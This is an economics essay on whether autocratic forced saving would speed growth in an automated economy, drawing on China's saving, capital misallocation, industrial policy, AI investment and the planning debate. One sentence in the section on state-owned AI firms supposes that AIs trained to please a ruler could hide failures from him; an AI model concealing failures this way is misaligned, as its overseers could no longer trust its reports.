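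Those 7 points are the closest thing to forced saving. Household income after taxes and transfers fell from 67% of output in the late 1990s to 58% in 2008. Banks paid depositors about 4% a year while the economy grew around 20% a year before adjusting for inflation. The central bank capped deposit rates until 2015, so savers subsidised companies and local governments that could borrow cheaply. State-owned firms paid out only 22% of their profits as dividends, about 10 points less than private firms. But millions of rural workers looking for factory jobs would have held wages down under any government, so policy caused only some of the 7 points.

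Low interest rates could also make households save more, because they need a bigger deposit to reach the same target. Zhang and colleagues found that this effect disappeared once they controlled for income differences between regions. Financial repression seems to have taken income from households without making them save more.

Most household saving was voluntary in a narrow sense. Zhang and colleagues attribute about half of the rise in household saving since the 1980s to demographic change, a quarter to housing reform, 17% to the loss of social insurance and 8% to rising inequality. They warn that these causes reinforce one another, so the shares are rough.

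Demographic change affects saving because parents with one child spend less on raising children and expect less support in old age. Families who happened to have twins saved about 10 percentage points less of their income than families with one child, which is good evidence that the number of children affects saving. The one-child policy forced people to have fewer children, but it did not force them to save. Fertility had also fallen from about six children per woman to below three before the policy began in 1980. A government that copied this approach would have to wait decades for the extra saving, and would lose it again as the population aged.

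Housing reform gave families a reason to save for a home, and many could not easily borrow instead. Coeurdacier, Guibaud and Jin (2015) estimate in *Credit Constraints and Growth in a Global Economy* that limits on household borrowing, together with differences in growth, explain about a third of the divergence in private saving between rich and emerging economies.

The loss of social insurance is harder to classify as forced saving, because the state did not order people to save but left them to insure themselves. State-owned firms laid off more than 27 million workers between 1997 and 2002, and the typical urban pension fell from nearly 80% of wages to below 50%.

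Household registration, or hukou, has a similar effect. It ties many public services to the place where a person is registered, so more than 200 million people who have moved to cities lack full benefits there. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find in *Reforms to Reduce China's High Household Savings* that urban households without an urban hukou save 6.8 percentage points more of their income than similar households with one. They also find that rural families save less where local governments spend more on health care and pensions.

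The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has estimated how much better policy could reduce this saving. The IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) estimates that doubling rural social spending would raise consumption by 1.8% of output, and that giving 100 million migrants an urban hukou would add another 1.0%. *How China's Economy Can Pivot to Consumption-led Growth* (Garcia-Macia, 2026) gives 2.4% for rural spending and 0.6% for registering 200 million migrants. Both totals are close to 3%. With tax changes and the rest of the IMF's advice, consumption would rise by about 4% of output over five years.

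By a rough upper estimate from these figures, Chinese policy forced saving equal to about 10% of national output. Household saving rose by about 25 percentage points of household income after the 1970s, and 17% of that rise is a little under 3% of national output. Adding all 7 points of missing household income brings the total to about 10%. Without this forced saving, China would still have saved around 36% of its output in 2017, about as much as South Korea, a democracy. China's government did force saving, but most of the difference in saving between China and the United States has other causes.

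### Productive firms without bank loans

High saving would help a country most if the money reached its best firms, and for much of China's boom it did not. *Growing Like China* (Song, Storesletten and Zilibotti, 2011) tries to explain two puzzles from the years after 1992. China invested 39% of its output on average, yet the return on capital stayed above 20%, where Solow's model predicts a large fall. China also sent savings abroad despite the high return at home. Its foreign reserves grew from $21 billion in 1992 to more than $2.1 trillion in mid-2009.

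Their explanation relies on two kinds of firm. State-owned firms are unproductive but can borrow from banks, while private firms are much more productive but have to invest mainly out of their own profits. Workers put their wages in banks, which can lend to state firms or buy foreign bonds. As private firms reinvest their profits, they hire workers away from state firms. The state firms then need fewer loans, so more of the workers' savings go abroad.

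While private firms can still hire workers away from state firms, the economy behaves like an AK economy, because a private firm that buys more machines can always find workers to run them. The average return on capital can even rise. Song and colleagues report that private firms earned about 9 percentage points more on their capital than state firms. Suppose private firms earned 19% and state firms 10%. If private firms went from owning a tenth of the capital to owning half, the average return would rise from 10.9% to 14.5%, even if no firm's own return changed. Once the state firms have no more workers to lose, returns start to fall, as Solow predicted.

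Private firms' share of the industrial workers in these two groups rose from 4% in 1998 to 56% in 2007, so China went through much of this change in a decade.

Depositors earned almost nothing after inflation in this period, and their money went largely to the firms that used it worst or to foreign borrowers. This is strong evidence against the idea that steering household savings caused the boom. Holding down household income may still have helped, since the fall in workers' share of output from 59% in 1998 to 47% in 2007 left private firms more profit to reinvest.

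The government later tried to fix the problem. *Unpacking China’s industrial policy and its implications for Europe* (García-Herrero and Schindowski, 2024) describes a policy of giving private firms the same access to finance as state firms, but within strategic goals that the state sets. Dotsey and Li estimate that changes in credit policy at first moved capital towards private firms and raised growth, but later distorted lending again and slowed growth, even as saving kept rising.

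### What later investment added

When China was growing by about 10% a year, it invested around 4 yuan for each yuan it added to yearly output. In 2025 it invested nearly 8 yuan, based on IMF figures that put investment at 38.8% of output and growth at 5%. The IMF's projections for 2030 imply 11.5 yuan. The ratio has therefore risen a good part of the way toward the Soviet Union's, which was at least 14 in the early 1980s.

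This ratio rises whenever growth slows, even if nobody wastes money, so it exaggerates the problem in a country whose workforce is shrinking. Roach, in *China's Economic Ascendancy?*, finds that the ratio of the total capital stock to output has soared in China, barely risen in Japan and fallen in the United States. He also cautions that returns should follow a different pattern in a developing country than in two rich ones. The return on capital is better evidence, and it fell sharply after 2008, to well below the returns in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

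Local governments made many of the weaker investments. They set up companies, known as local government financing vehicles, that could borrow outside the official budget to build roads, business parks and housing. The central government counted 14.3 trillion yuan of "hidden" local debt at the end of 2023, about 10.6% of output. The IMF estimates that these companies owe about four times that much, and says many of them cannot cover even their running costs.

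Property also absorbed a large amount of saving. Housing investment peaked at 12.3% of output in 2020 and had halved to 6.1% by 2025. At the 2025 rate of sales, unsold homes would take 30 months to sell. The IMF estimates that finishing homes that buyers have already paid for would cost the central government around 5% of a year's output. China was trying to build factories and could have used much of this saving elsewhere.

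Total investment fell in 2026. Xinhua's *China's fixed-asset investment down 8.1 pct in first 10 months* (2026) reports declines of 21.6% in property, 5.1% in infrastructure and 2.9% in manufacturing. Yu (2026), in *China's Fixed-Asset Investment Decline Deepens*, blames the property slump and a shortage of money for infrastructure. The fall began in 2025, when Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* (2025) found that investment from July to November was 11% lower than in the same months of 2024. An autocracy evidently cannot keep investment up just by deciding to, since developers and local governments did much of China's investing and cut back when they ran short of money.

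The state could still redirect the remaining investment. Over the same ten months, investment in making integrated circuits rose by 13.8% and investment in information services by 20.5%. The mix of investment can matter more than the total, as in Binder's model, so investing less overall but more in chip factories might not weaken China in a race to automate.

Official figures may overstate China's growth. Rhodium estimated growth of 2.4–2.8% in a year when the government reported 5%, according to the Oman Observer's *Historic shift underway in China’s economy*. If that is right and investment was as high as reported, China invested about 15 yuan for each extra yuan of output. But Rhodium also thinks investment was lower than reported, which would reduce the 15-yuan estimate.

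### Price wars and the cost of industrial policy

Chinese officials use the word "involution" for competition so fierce that everyone loses money. It happens partly because dozens of cities subsidise the same industries. SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a summary from a Stanford research centre, reports that industrial policy works best when a city supports something it is already good at. Firms in cities that copy others end up with lower revenue, profits and productivity.

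Solar panels are the clearest case. According to Sorensen's *China Says It Has Too Much Competition*, China is on track to make five to eight times as many as its projected domestic demand. China Economic Review's *Beijing moves to rein in solar price war* (2026) reports that polysilicon, the main material in most panels, was selling for less than the average producer's cost. In September 2026 the government issued accounting rules to help regulators catch firms selling below cost. Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026) quotes an official who worries that such firms drive out better ones.

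*Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025) estimates that this support costs about 4% of output a year. The figure adds up cash subsidies, tax breaks, cheap loans and cheap land for favoured industries, using land records and the accounts of listed companies. The paper also estimates that the support lowers total factor productivity by about 1.2% by moving capital and workers to where they are less productive. The IMF's review puts the loss of output at about 2%. Chinese officials reply that unlisted firms get less help than listed ones, so the true cost is lower. But the estimate leaves out some kinds of support, such as money from state investment funds.

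A productivity loss of 1.2% is surprisingly small for a country that spends so much on favoured industries. In the earlier AK example, it would lower the high saver's growth by less than 0.15 percentage points. Industrial policy therefore cannot explain most of the fall in China's returns. Empty flats and little-used roads probably explain more of it, and this estimate does not cover them.

### What a model without compulsion predicts

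Economists can also ask how much China would have invested if its people had chosen what was best for them. *The Neoclassical Growth of China* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ohanian and Yao, 2026) presents a model in which a household decides how much to save, much as in Ramsey's rule. The model uses China's actual productivity, which rose quickly as the country caught up with the United States, but leaves out state banks, industrial policy and trade.

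The model reproduces China's growth well and roughly matches its investment rate until 2008. If the model is right, China's high investment in its best years was about what a patient population would have chosen anyway, because catching up made investment so rewarding. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues attribute 80% of the growth in income per person since 1978 to productivity, though such estimates depend on method, as the argument over Singapore showed.

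After 2008 China invested more than the model predicts and earned less on it. One explanation is that officials invested for political reasons. Another is that official figures overstated investment. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues cite an estimate that the official investment rate for 2016 was about seven percentage points too high, and with the corrected figures the model fits again. Neither explanation helps the case for forced saving, because compulsion either produced extra investment that earned little or hardly raised investment at all.

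They also use the model to forecast, assuming that China's productivity will follow the path that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan took at the same stage, which would leave it permanently at about 45% of the American level. They take population forecasts from the United Nations, which expects China to have 633 million people in 2100. On these assumptions, the American economy grows faster than China's by 2034, and in 2100 China's income per person is 38% of America's.

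The result is sensitive to the productivity assumption. If Chinese productivity moves toward 70% of the American level, as in the other three economies, China's income per person reaches 72% of America's by 2100, and American growth does not overtake China's until 2055. China would still have about 1.5 times as many people as America, so its economy would be around 8% larger than America's instead of a little over half the size.

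Full automation would make the forecast much less useful. In the model, China's growth slows for three reasons. Two of them, a shrinking population and a limit on how many of its people work, would not hold back an economy run by machines. The third, slower progress in catching up on technology, could remain.

### Industries where state support worked

The best evidence for China's approach comes from particular industries. The IMF criticises the country's growth model at length in its review, but accepts that the model has produced "technological advances and gains in international market share".

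The International Energy Agency reports that China has more than 80% of the world's capacity at every main stage of making solar panels. China also makes over three quarters of the world's batteries and built about 70% of the electric cars produced in 2024. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in Chinese factories that year, more than in the rest of the world combined and nearly nine times as many as in the United States. Chinese firms supplied more than half of them, whereas foreign firms had dominated the market a decade earlier.

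Electricity may be the most important of these for automated growth. China generates more than twice as much as the United States. In 2024 it added over 400 gigawatts of capacity, about a third of total US capacity. Most of that was solar and wind, which produce less per gigawatt than gas or nuclear plants, but the gap with the United States is still very large.

The price wars also look less wasteful in these industries. A solar factory that loses money is a bad investment for its owner, but its panels still work. A country that wanted to double its power supply quickly could use factories able to meet five times its normal demand, whereas the Soviet Union's unfinished buildings had no such use. China gives part of this benefit away, though, because every panel it exports below cost subsidizes a foreign buyer, who may be a rival.

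It is less clear that these successes needed a high national saving rate. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that China spent about $231 billion supporting electric vehicles from 2009 to 2023. That is around $15 billion a year, or a little over 0.1% of output, though the estimate excludes cheap land and loans. A democracy that saved half as much as China could afford this. China's leading car and battery makers, BYD and CATL, are also private companies that had to beat many competitors. Over a decade of state support for the same industries and a huge home market seem to have helped most.

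### Who has spent more on AI

The United States has spent several times as much as China on AI data centres despite having a lower saving rate, so a high saving rate does not decide who builds the most. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled ahead of the others. It proposes to keep the United States ahead through faster innovation, deregulation, new infrastructure and technology exports, none of which requires Americans to consume less.

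In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $400 billion on buildings and equipment, mostly for AI. Early in 2026 they planned to spend about $650 billion that year. Some of this money goes to data centres abroad or to other uses, such as Amazon's warehouses, but spending by other American companies adds to the total.

Bank of America forecast that China's AI capital spending would be 600–700 billion yuan ($84–98 billion) in 2025, with the government providing more than half. Alibaba, one of the largest private investors, had promised 380 billion yuan over three years.

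The Gulf monarchies have cheap energy and large savings from oil, and state funds pay for most of what they build. In Abu Dhabi, the state-linked company G42 is developing a campus planned for 5 gigawatts, with OpenAI as a customer for the first gigawatt. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which has similar ambitions. Gulf governments don't publish a yearly total that would allow a direct comparison, but most of these plans were still years from completion at the start of 2026. The Gulf funds also invest heavily in American AI companies, so some autocratic savings have helped pay for the American build-out.

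The United States saves little but can pay for AI, mainly because AI is still a small part of its economy. The four companies' spending in 2025 was about 1.3% of American output and 6% of American investment. Most of the money came from their own profits. They earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year from advertising, software and online shopping, and their shareholders let them reinvest it. In effect, the owners of a few firms have a very high saving rate even though the country doesn't. The United States also borrows from abroad.

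China's forecast AI spending was only about 1.2% of its total investment. If it had put 6% of its investment into AI, as the United States did, it would have spent over 3 trillion yuan, or roughly $450 billion. So a lack of savings did not limit China's AI spending in 2025.

This comparison may not hold for much longer if spending keeps growing. The 2026 plans come to about 2% of American output. After three more doublings, AI would take 16% of output, and after a fourth it would take more than the country now invests in total. Americans would then have to consume less, borrow far more from abroad or give up most other investment. Capital markets have shown they can fund the start of a build-out, which is a much easier test than the one in premise 5.

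### Borrowing and the fall in AI shares

The American companies' spending has already begun to outgrow their profits. The largest of them, including Oracle, sold about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, roughly four times their average over the previous five years. Meta also set up a joint venture for a data centre in Louisiana. The venture raised about $27 billion, mostly from outside investors, and Meta rents the building from it. Borrowing kept growing in 2026, and in the autumn the shares of AI companies fell sharply.

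A fall in share prices hurts firms that need new money, while a company like Alphabet can keep building with its profits. If a start-up plans to raise $20 billion by selling shares and its share price falls by a quarter, it has to sell a third more shares to raise the same amount, and its existing owners may refuse. Lenders are also likely to ask for higher interest. So the more the build-out depends on borrowing, the more easily a change in investors' mood could interrupt it.

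Supporters of forced saving could reasonably call this a weakness. A state that controls the banks can keep them lending through a panic. If AI investment were going to pay off within a few years, a country that paused it for two of those years because investors were nervous would lose a lot.

But being able to stop investing is also useful. Chinese banks kept lending to developers and local governments long after returns had fallen, which left the country with debt and empty homes. Investors who sell AI shares may be wrong, but they force companies to explain how data centres will make money before building more. China's investment was also falling in the autumn of 2026, so state direction had not prevented a shortage of finance. We cannot tell from one bad season for shares which kind of interruption does more harm over a decade.

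### How chip controls distort the comparison

Since October 2022 the United States has banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, along with much of the equipment needed to make them. Chinese companies might have spent far more if they could have bought the chips they wanted, so their low spending is weak evidence of how much a high-saving autocracy would choose to invest in AI.

The controls also make spending a poor measure of how much computing each country gets. A Chinese company that has to use weaker chips needs more of them, and more electricity, to do the same work. China's plentiful electricity partly makes up for this. In the United States, companies are often short of electricity instead, and wait for a grid connection or install their own gas turbines to run chips they have already ordered.

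The gap also comes partly from Chinese policy. In 2025 the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that the United States still allowed, because it wanted them to use Chinese ones. The American controls have also varied in strength. In December 2025, President Trump said he would permit sales of the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's best. Meanwhile, China has invested more in making its own chips. A state chip fund raised 344 billion yuan in 2024, and the growth in circuit investment in 2026 suggests that the effort continued.

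The Gulf states also need American permission to buy advanced chips. In November 2025 the American government allowed G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each. Humain alone had planned to install several hundred thousand within five years. The Gulf states had the money, land and energy to build, and no voters to persuade, but their pace depended on American approval.

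## What misplaced investment costs, and whether AI would place it better

The AK model assumes that every unit a country invests becomes fully productive capital. The Soviet Union's unfinished buildings and China's surplus flats show how far actual investment can fall short of this. To allow for waste, let q be the fraction of its potential productivity that a country's investment achieves. The growth rate becomes

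g = s × q × A − δ.

Suppose an autocracy invests 70% of its output, while a democracy with the same technology invests 45% and wastes nothing. They grow equally fast when 0.70 × q = 0.45, so the autocracy needs a q of at least 0.64 to keep up. At that q, with the earlier values of A = 0.30 and δ = 0.05, both would grow at 8.5% a year. The autocracy would grow at 13.9% if its q were 0.9, and at 5.5% if it were 0.5.

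This is a fairly low bar. Since 45 is 64% of 70, the autocracy could waste everything it invested beyond the democracy's rate and still keep pace. It would fall behind only if coercion also spoiled investments that would otherwise have gone well. If the two tied, though, the autocracy's people would do badly, because they would give up an extra 25% of output and get nothing for it.

Automation increases the losses from wasted investment as well as the gains from saving. In Solow's model, with a capital share of one third, a country that wastes a fifth of its investment ends up about 11% poorer than it would have been, and the gap then stops growing. In the AK example, the same waste cuts the autocracy's growth from 16% to 11.8%. After twenty years its economy is 57% smaller than it would have been, and the gap keeps widening. If a unit of capital produced 0.69 units of gross output a year,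 as in the earlier examples based on Binder's estimates, wasting a fifth of investment would cut the autocracy's growth by nearly 10 percentage points.

### How economists measure misallocation

Suppose two firms have identical technology, but only one has political connections. The connected firm borrows from a state bank at 4%, while the other borrows from informal lenders at 20%. Each firm borrows until its last unit of capital just covers the interest, so a unit of capital moved from the connected firm to the other would produce five times as much. If each firm's output rises with the square root of its capital, the connected firm has 25 times as much capital as the other. Splitting the same capital equally would raise their joint output by 20%, so q is about 0.83.

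Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, looked for gaps like this in the accounts of hundreds of thousands of factories. They compared revenue productivity, a plant's revenue per combined unit of capital and labour. Without distortions, it should be the same for every plant in an industry. A more efficient plant should attract more capital and labour, and its price should fall as it sells more, until its revenue productivity is no higher than other plants'. If large gaps remain, something such as cheap credit for rivals is probably keeping good plants too small.

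Let V be the variance of the logarithm of revenue productivity within an industry, and let m measure how readily buyers switch between the products of different plants. If the gaps follow a bell curve in logarithms, then

q = e^(−mV/2).

Hsieh and Klenow set m at 3, the low end of the usual estimates. In China in 2005, a plant at the 90th percentile had 4.9 times the revenue productivity of one at the 10th. The American ratio in 1997 was 3.3. These ratios imply a q of about 0.56 for China and 0.72 for the United States, close to the 0.53 and 0.70 from Hsieh and Klenow's full calculation.

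Even American factories, then, seem to fall well short of perfect allocation, so comparing China with the United States is fairer than comparing it with an ideal. Hsieh and Klenow estimate that allocating resources as well as the United States did would have raised Chinese manufacturing productivity by 50% in 1998 and 30% in 2005. These estimates imply that China's q relative to America's was 0.67 in 1998 and 0.77 in 2005. In the example above, an autocracy with a relative q of 0.67 would barely outgrow its rival, while one with 0.77 would grow at 11.2% against the rival's 8.5%.

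India, a democracy, did no better. Its relative q fell from about 0.71 in 1987 to 0.63 in 1994, despite economic reforms. Klenow (2022) lists as a general fact that revenue productivity varies more in developing economies than in advanced ones, so some of China's misallocation probably came from being poor.

State ownership also explains only a small part of the problem. Chinese state-owned plants had 41% lower revenue productivity than private domestic ones, as if the state were paying them to stay open. But ownership accounts for only a little over 5% of the variation in revenue productivity between Chinese plants. Ownership, age, size and region together explain less than 10%. The 1.2% productivity loss that Garcia-Macia and colleagues attribute to China's industrial policies is also small next to these gaps. They find that subsidies cause some firms to produce too much, while trade and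 regulatory barriers cause others to produce too little.

Hsieh and Klenow's model also implies that automation would make misallocation matter more, by raising capital's share of income. Higher productivity leads a country to accumulate more capital, which raises output further. A 1% rise in productivity eventually raises output by 1/(1 − α)%, where α is capital's share. With a share of about one half, the 30% productivity gain available to China in 2005 would eventually have raised manufacturing output by 67%. With a share of 0.9, the same gain would raise output almost fourteenfold. The effect grows without limit as the share approaches one.

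### Whether the gaps are real

Errors in factories' accounts can look like misallocation. *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?* (Bils, Klenow and Ruane, 2020) shows how to detect some of these errors by following plants over time. Suppose a plant earns 100 but its records always overstate this by 50, which makes it look unusually productive. If the plant doubles in size, its inputs rise by 100% but its recorded revenue rises only 67%, from 150 to 250. So when a plant looks very productive but its recorded revenue grows more slowly than its inputs, its records are probably wrong.

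Correcting for these errors reduced the potential gains from better allocation by 20% in India and 60% in the United States. Without the correction, American manufacturing seemed to have fallen from three fifths of its potential productivity in 1978 to one third in 2013, a lower share than India's. The corrected American share stayed above two thirds, and better allocation made American manufacturing 10 to 50% more productive than India's in all but one year.

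So measurement error inflated the gaps in both countries, but correcting for it made India look worse relative to the United States. Bils and colleagues did not make this correction for China, so China's relative q could be higher or lower than 0.77. They also mention an objection by Rotemberg and White (2017), whose work suggests that American allocation may look better partly because American statisticians fill in missing answers, while Indian statisticians perhaps do not.

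These estimates compare factories within the same industry, so they leave out the waste when a state builds too many steelworks or an airport that nobody uses. They also measure how well a country uses all its capital, whereas premise 3 depends on how well it uses the extra capital that forced saving pays for.

### Why compelled investment goes wrong

The best-known explanation comes from the Hungarian economist János Kornai's *Economics of Shortage* (1980), which argued that the "soft budget constraint" of socialist firms made their managers demand too much investment, just as soft budgets had led Soviet factories to hire extra workers. A manager who would keep his job if a new plant failed had good reason to ask for one. Together, managers therefore requested more investment than the country could afford, and planners had to choose among the requests with little reliable information about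 returns. Managers also had an incentive to understate a project's cost, because officials would rarely abandon it once construction had begun.

Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in 1995 why even a sensible state might keep funding a bad project. Suppose a factory costs 100 to start, turns out to need another 60, and will then produce goods worth 80. The state should not have started a factory that costs 160 in total. But once it has spent the first 100, spending 60 more to get 80 is worthwhile, so it finishes the factory. Managers know this and propose more bad factories. Private lenders can face the same choice, but a small lender often cannot afford the second payment, and new lenders are harder to persuade to fund it.

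Forced saving makes this problem worse because it puts savings in the hands of one lender. It also removes a check on that lender, because workers with compulsory accounts cannot move their money elsewhere if it lends badly, as depositors with a choice of banks can.

A state lender may also have reasons to fund projects it knows are bad. Asim Khwaja and Atif Mian found in 2005 that politically connected firms in Pakistan borrowed 45% more than other firms and defaulted 50% more often. Only government banks favored them. Elections do not prevent political lending, and Shawn Cole (2009) found that India's public banks increased farm lending in election years.

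Officials who fear punishment also hide failure. During the Great Leap Forward, China raised the share of national income it invested from about 25% in 1957 to 44% in 1959. Local officials competed to report enormous harvests, and the government announced a 1958 grain crop of 375 million tons when the true figure was around 200 million. The government believed it had food to spare, so it moved millions of farmers into construction and steelmaking and took too much grain from those who remained. Tens of millions of people starved, and the investment drive collapsed. q fell so low that forcing more saving made the economy smaller.

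Markets also waste capital, particularly in booms. Investors in Britain's railway mania of the 1840s paid for lines that competed for the same passengers. In the late 1990s, American telecommunications companies laid so much optical fibre that they were using only a few percent of its capacity by 2002. Some of the fibre became useful later, but many of the companies had gone bankrupt by then. Bankruptcy is painful, but it stops failed companies from getting more capital, whereas soft budgets let them keep getting it.

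A q of 1 is therefore too high for the democracy in the first example. If its q were two thirds, roughly the corrected American figure, the autocracy could match it with a q of only 0.43.

### The calculation debate

Even a government with honest officials and hard budgets would have to know where capital was most useful. Economists began arguing in 1920 about whether a state that owned all the capital could know this. Ludwig von Mises argued that it could not, and his reasoning had four steps:

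1. To choose between methods of production, planners have to compare different goods in a common unit.
2. Prices are the only workable unit.
3. Capital goods have meaningful prices only if separate owners trade them.
4. A state that owns all the capital has nobody to trade with.

Suppose engineers can build a bridge with either 100 tons of steel or 60 tons of steel and 500 tons of concrete. They can work out that both bridges would stand. But Mises thought that without prices, they could not tell which bridge would take less away from the country's other production.

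Oskar Lange rejected the third step in the 1930s. He proposed that a planning board could set prices and tell managers to treat them as given. The board would raise the price of steel when it ran short and lower it when it piled up. Leonid Kantorovich then showed that planners could calculate such prices. If one more ton of steel would let a country make two more pumps, after rearranging everything else in the best way, then a ton of steel is worth two pumps. So capital goods can have meaningful values without trade if the planner has the right data.

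Friedrich Hayek attacked this last condition. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) recounts his 1945 argument that the data are never "given" to a single mind. Much of the relevant knowledge is local and short-lived, such as which lorry is about to make a journey half empty. Some of it is tacit, like a mechanic's sense that an engine sounds wrong. People cannot send all this to a planning board in time for it to be useful, but they can act on it themselves if they know the prices of what they buy and sell. Hayek concluded that the people with this knowledge should make the decisions.

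*The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) separates Hayek's claim that useful knowledge is dispersed and changes too quickly to centralise from his conclusion that decisions must be decentralised. Advanced AI could make the claim about knowledge less true. It could also allow decentralised decisions without private owners, which neither side of the original debate had in mind.

### What AI would and would not solve

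Computing is now the easy part of economic planning. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which favours planning, notes that even opponents of planning accept this. It suggests using machine learning to forecast demand for things people buy in fairly steady patterns. That would help with bread and electricity, but much less with products nobody has bought before.

A recent simulation in which planning outperformed markets gave the planner much of the knowledge that Hayek said planners would lack. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) simulated economies with 150 industries and scored how badly each system served them. The planner's average loss was 0.10, compared with 0.31 for a market and 0.27 for a market with extra trading and hedging. But the planner knew which inputs every industry needed, while the market's firms did not use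 this information. The market also had only 140 firms for 150 industries, so in one representative economy about 41% of industries had no firm. Fernández Salguero points out these problems and says that the results do not establish that planning is better.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make a more careful case that AI favours central control. In their model, a headquarters works with two local managers, who might each run a café in a chain. A manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because she could still profit from that knowledge if she left the chain. If nobody else can acquire her knowledge, she should own the café, which is Hayek's conclusion. If AI can record the knowledge and pass it to headquarters, this argument for local ownership no longer applies, and the benefits of coordination may make it better for headquarters to own both cafés.

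They derive a condition for when it does. Let λ be the factor by which common control raises the value of a manager's extra effort, and let α now be the fraction of that value she could get alone. Central ownership is certainly better if

λ > 1 + 3α.

If she could get 20% of the value alone, common control would have to make her extra effort at least 60% more valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. Central ownership might still be better with a smaller increase.

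Goldfarb replies in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that knowledge could also flow from the center to local owners. A chain's headquarters knows a lot about marketing and supply, and a café owner who could get that knowledge from a good AI might no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms supports sweeping conclusions about command economies. His reply is convincing for firms run by people, but less so for a state that controls the most powerful AI and can decide who else may use it.

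Hayek's argument would probably be weaker in an economy of robots than in any economy so far. A robot that detects a worn bearing can send all its sensor data, and another robot could copy any of its skills. Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?* takes the opposite view of today's AI, quoting Hayek's remark that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics" and inferring that even an all-powerful language model could not handle it. But a language model trained on text is a poor proxy for billions of machines reporting continuously on their own work.

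Information about what people want is harder to collect. A listener commenting on Forethought's interview with Davidson and MacAskill said that prices do two things. They help compute an allocation, which a very advanced AI could do without prices, and they reveal how much people want things, which the AI might not be able to find out any other way. A person can easily tell a planner that he badly needs a larger flat, but whether he gives up a holiday to get one is better evidence.

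This problem is less serious, though, for a government that mainly wants growth or weapons. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, consumers get almost nothing, so the planner hardly needs to know what they like. The planner still needs to know what factories can produce, which depends on honest reporting that robots might make easier. The planner also needs to know which new designs will work. That requires experiments, and a single planner may not try enough different ideas. This is easy to leave out of a model of planning. Fernández Salguero's simulation, for example, treats innovation as something that can fall short but includes no way for anyone to invent a product.

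### State ownership with competing AI firms

In a note to their essay, Trammell and Patel point out that a state could own all the capital without relying on a single planner, by letting AI entrepreneurs compete. Each AI would run its own venture, try new products and track only the prices and local details that mattered to it. People would receive cash from the state and choose what to buy, so consumer prices would still reflect what they wanted.

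This arrangement would answer most of Mises's and Hayek's objections. Separate AI firms would trade capital goods even if they had the same ultimate owner, and they would act on local knowledge without sending it to a ministry. It would also improve on Lange's scheme, whose managers had little to gain from following the rules well, because a state could train AI managers to pursue profit and could copy the successful ones.

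AI would not remove Kornai's problem. The state would own the failing firms as well as the successful ones, and a ruler might still rescue a factory because it was in his home province or made a missile he liked. Trammell and Patel suggest elsewhere in their essay that AIs may be much better than people at committing to a policy. A ruler could therefore hand lending decisions to an AI that never refinanced failures. But he would have to leave it alone, and few institutions can stop an autocrat from interfering. He might also train his AIs to please him, in which case they could hide failures more skilfully than the officials of 1958 did.

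Democracies could use the same tools, so better planning would not by itself give autocracies an advantage, but it would make differences in saving matter more. If both countries in the first example have a q of two thirds, the autocracy grows 5 percentage points a year faster. If AI raises q to 1 in both, the gap widens to 7.5 points, because the autocracy invests more and so gains more from the same rise in q.

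### Facial recognition in China

There is also some evidence that an autocrat's demands can make an industry more inventive. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched reports of thousands of protests and other unrest in China with government purchasing records. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI in the months after unrest. The purchases seem to have helped suppress protests, since good weather, which normally brings more people out, had less effect where the police had already bought more of this technology.

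The companies that sold it also became more productive. In the two years after winning a government contract, they released about 49% more software than before, including products for commercial customers. Data is a likely reason. In a related paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that companies developed more commercial software after contracts that gave them access to more police video. A company can use what it learns from that video in a system for shops or banks, so spending on repression also paid for useful technology.

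Facial recognition is an unusually favourable case. Autocrats want it more than most governments do, and their police collect exactly the data that companies need to improve it. A maker of machine tools would gain nothing comparable from a contract with the police. We also learn little from a count of software products about their value, or about what the same engineers would have made if the state had not hired them. Democracies can create this kind of demand too. In the early 1960s, American military and space programmes bought nearly all of the first integrated circuits, long before ordinary companies could afford them.

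## Whether faster accumulation becomes lasting dominance

Suppose an autocracy saves more than its rivals and wastes little enough of the money to grow faster than they do. It may still start well behind them. If its rival's economy is R times as large as its own, and it grows faster by Δg a year, it catches up after

T = ln(R)/Δg

years. A country half its rival's size catches up in about seven years if the gap in growth is 0.1, and in under two if the gap is 0.4. Starting size matters less than one might expect, because a country a quarter of its rival's size needs only twice as long as one half its size.

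China's economy is a little under two thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates, so with a gap of 0.1 it would catch up in four to five years. It is already ahead in manufacturing.

Timing can easily outweigh saving, though. If one country automates a year before the other and grows at 0.6 during that year, it becomes 1.8 times as large, almost the same advantage as starting at twice the size. A rival that started at the same size and then grows faster by 0.2 a year needs three years to catch up, or six and a half if it started at half the size. Extra saving does little in the first years, while machine tools are scarce, so a government might gain more by approving power lines and factories quickly than by cutting consumption.

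### Where the savings go

The formula is a good guide to the effect of saving only if countries invest their savings at home. In 1980, the economists Martin Feldstein and Charles Horioka tested whether rich countries do, and found that those with high saving rates also had high investment rates. If money moved freely across borders, savers would send it wherever it earned most, and a country that saved more would have no particular reason to invest more at home.

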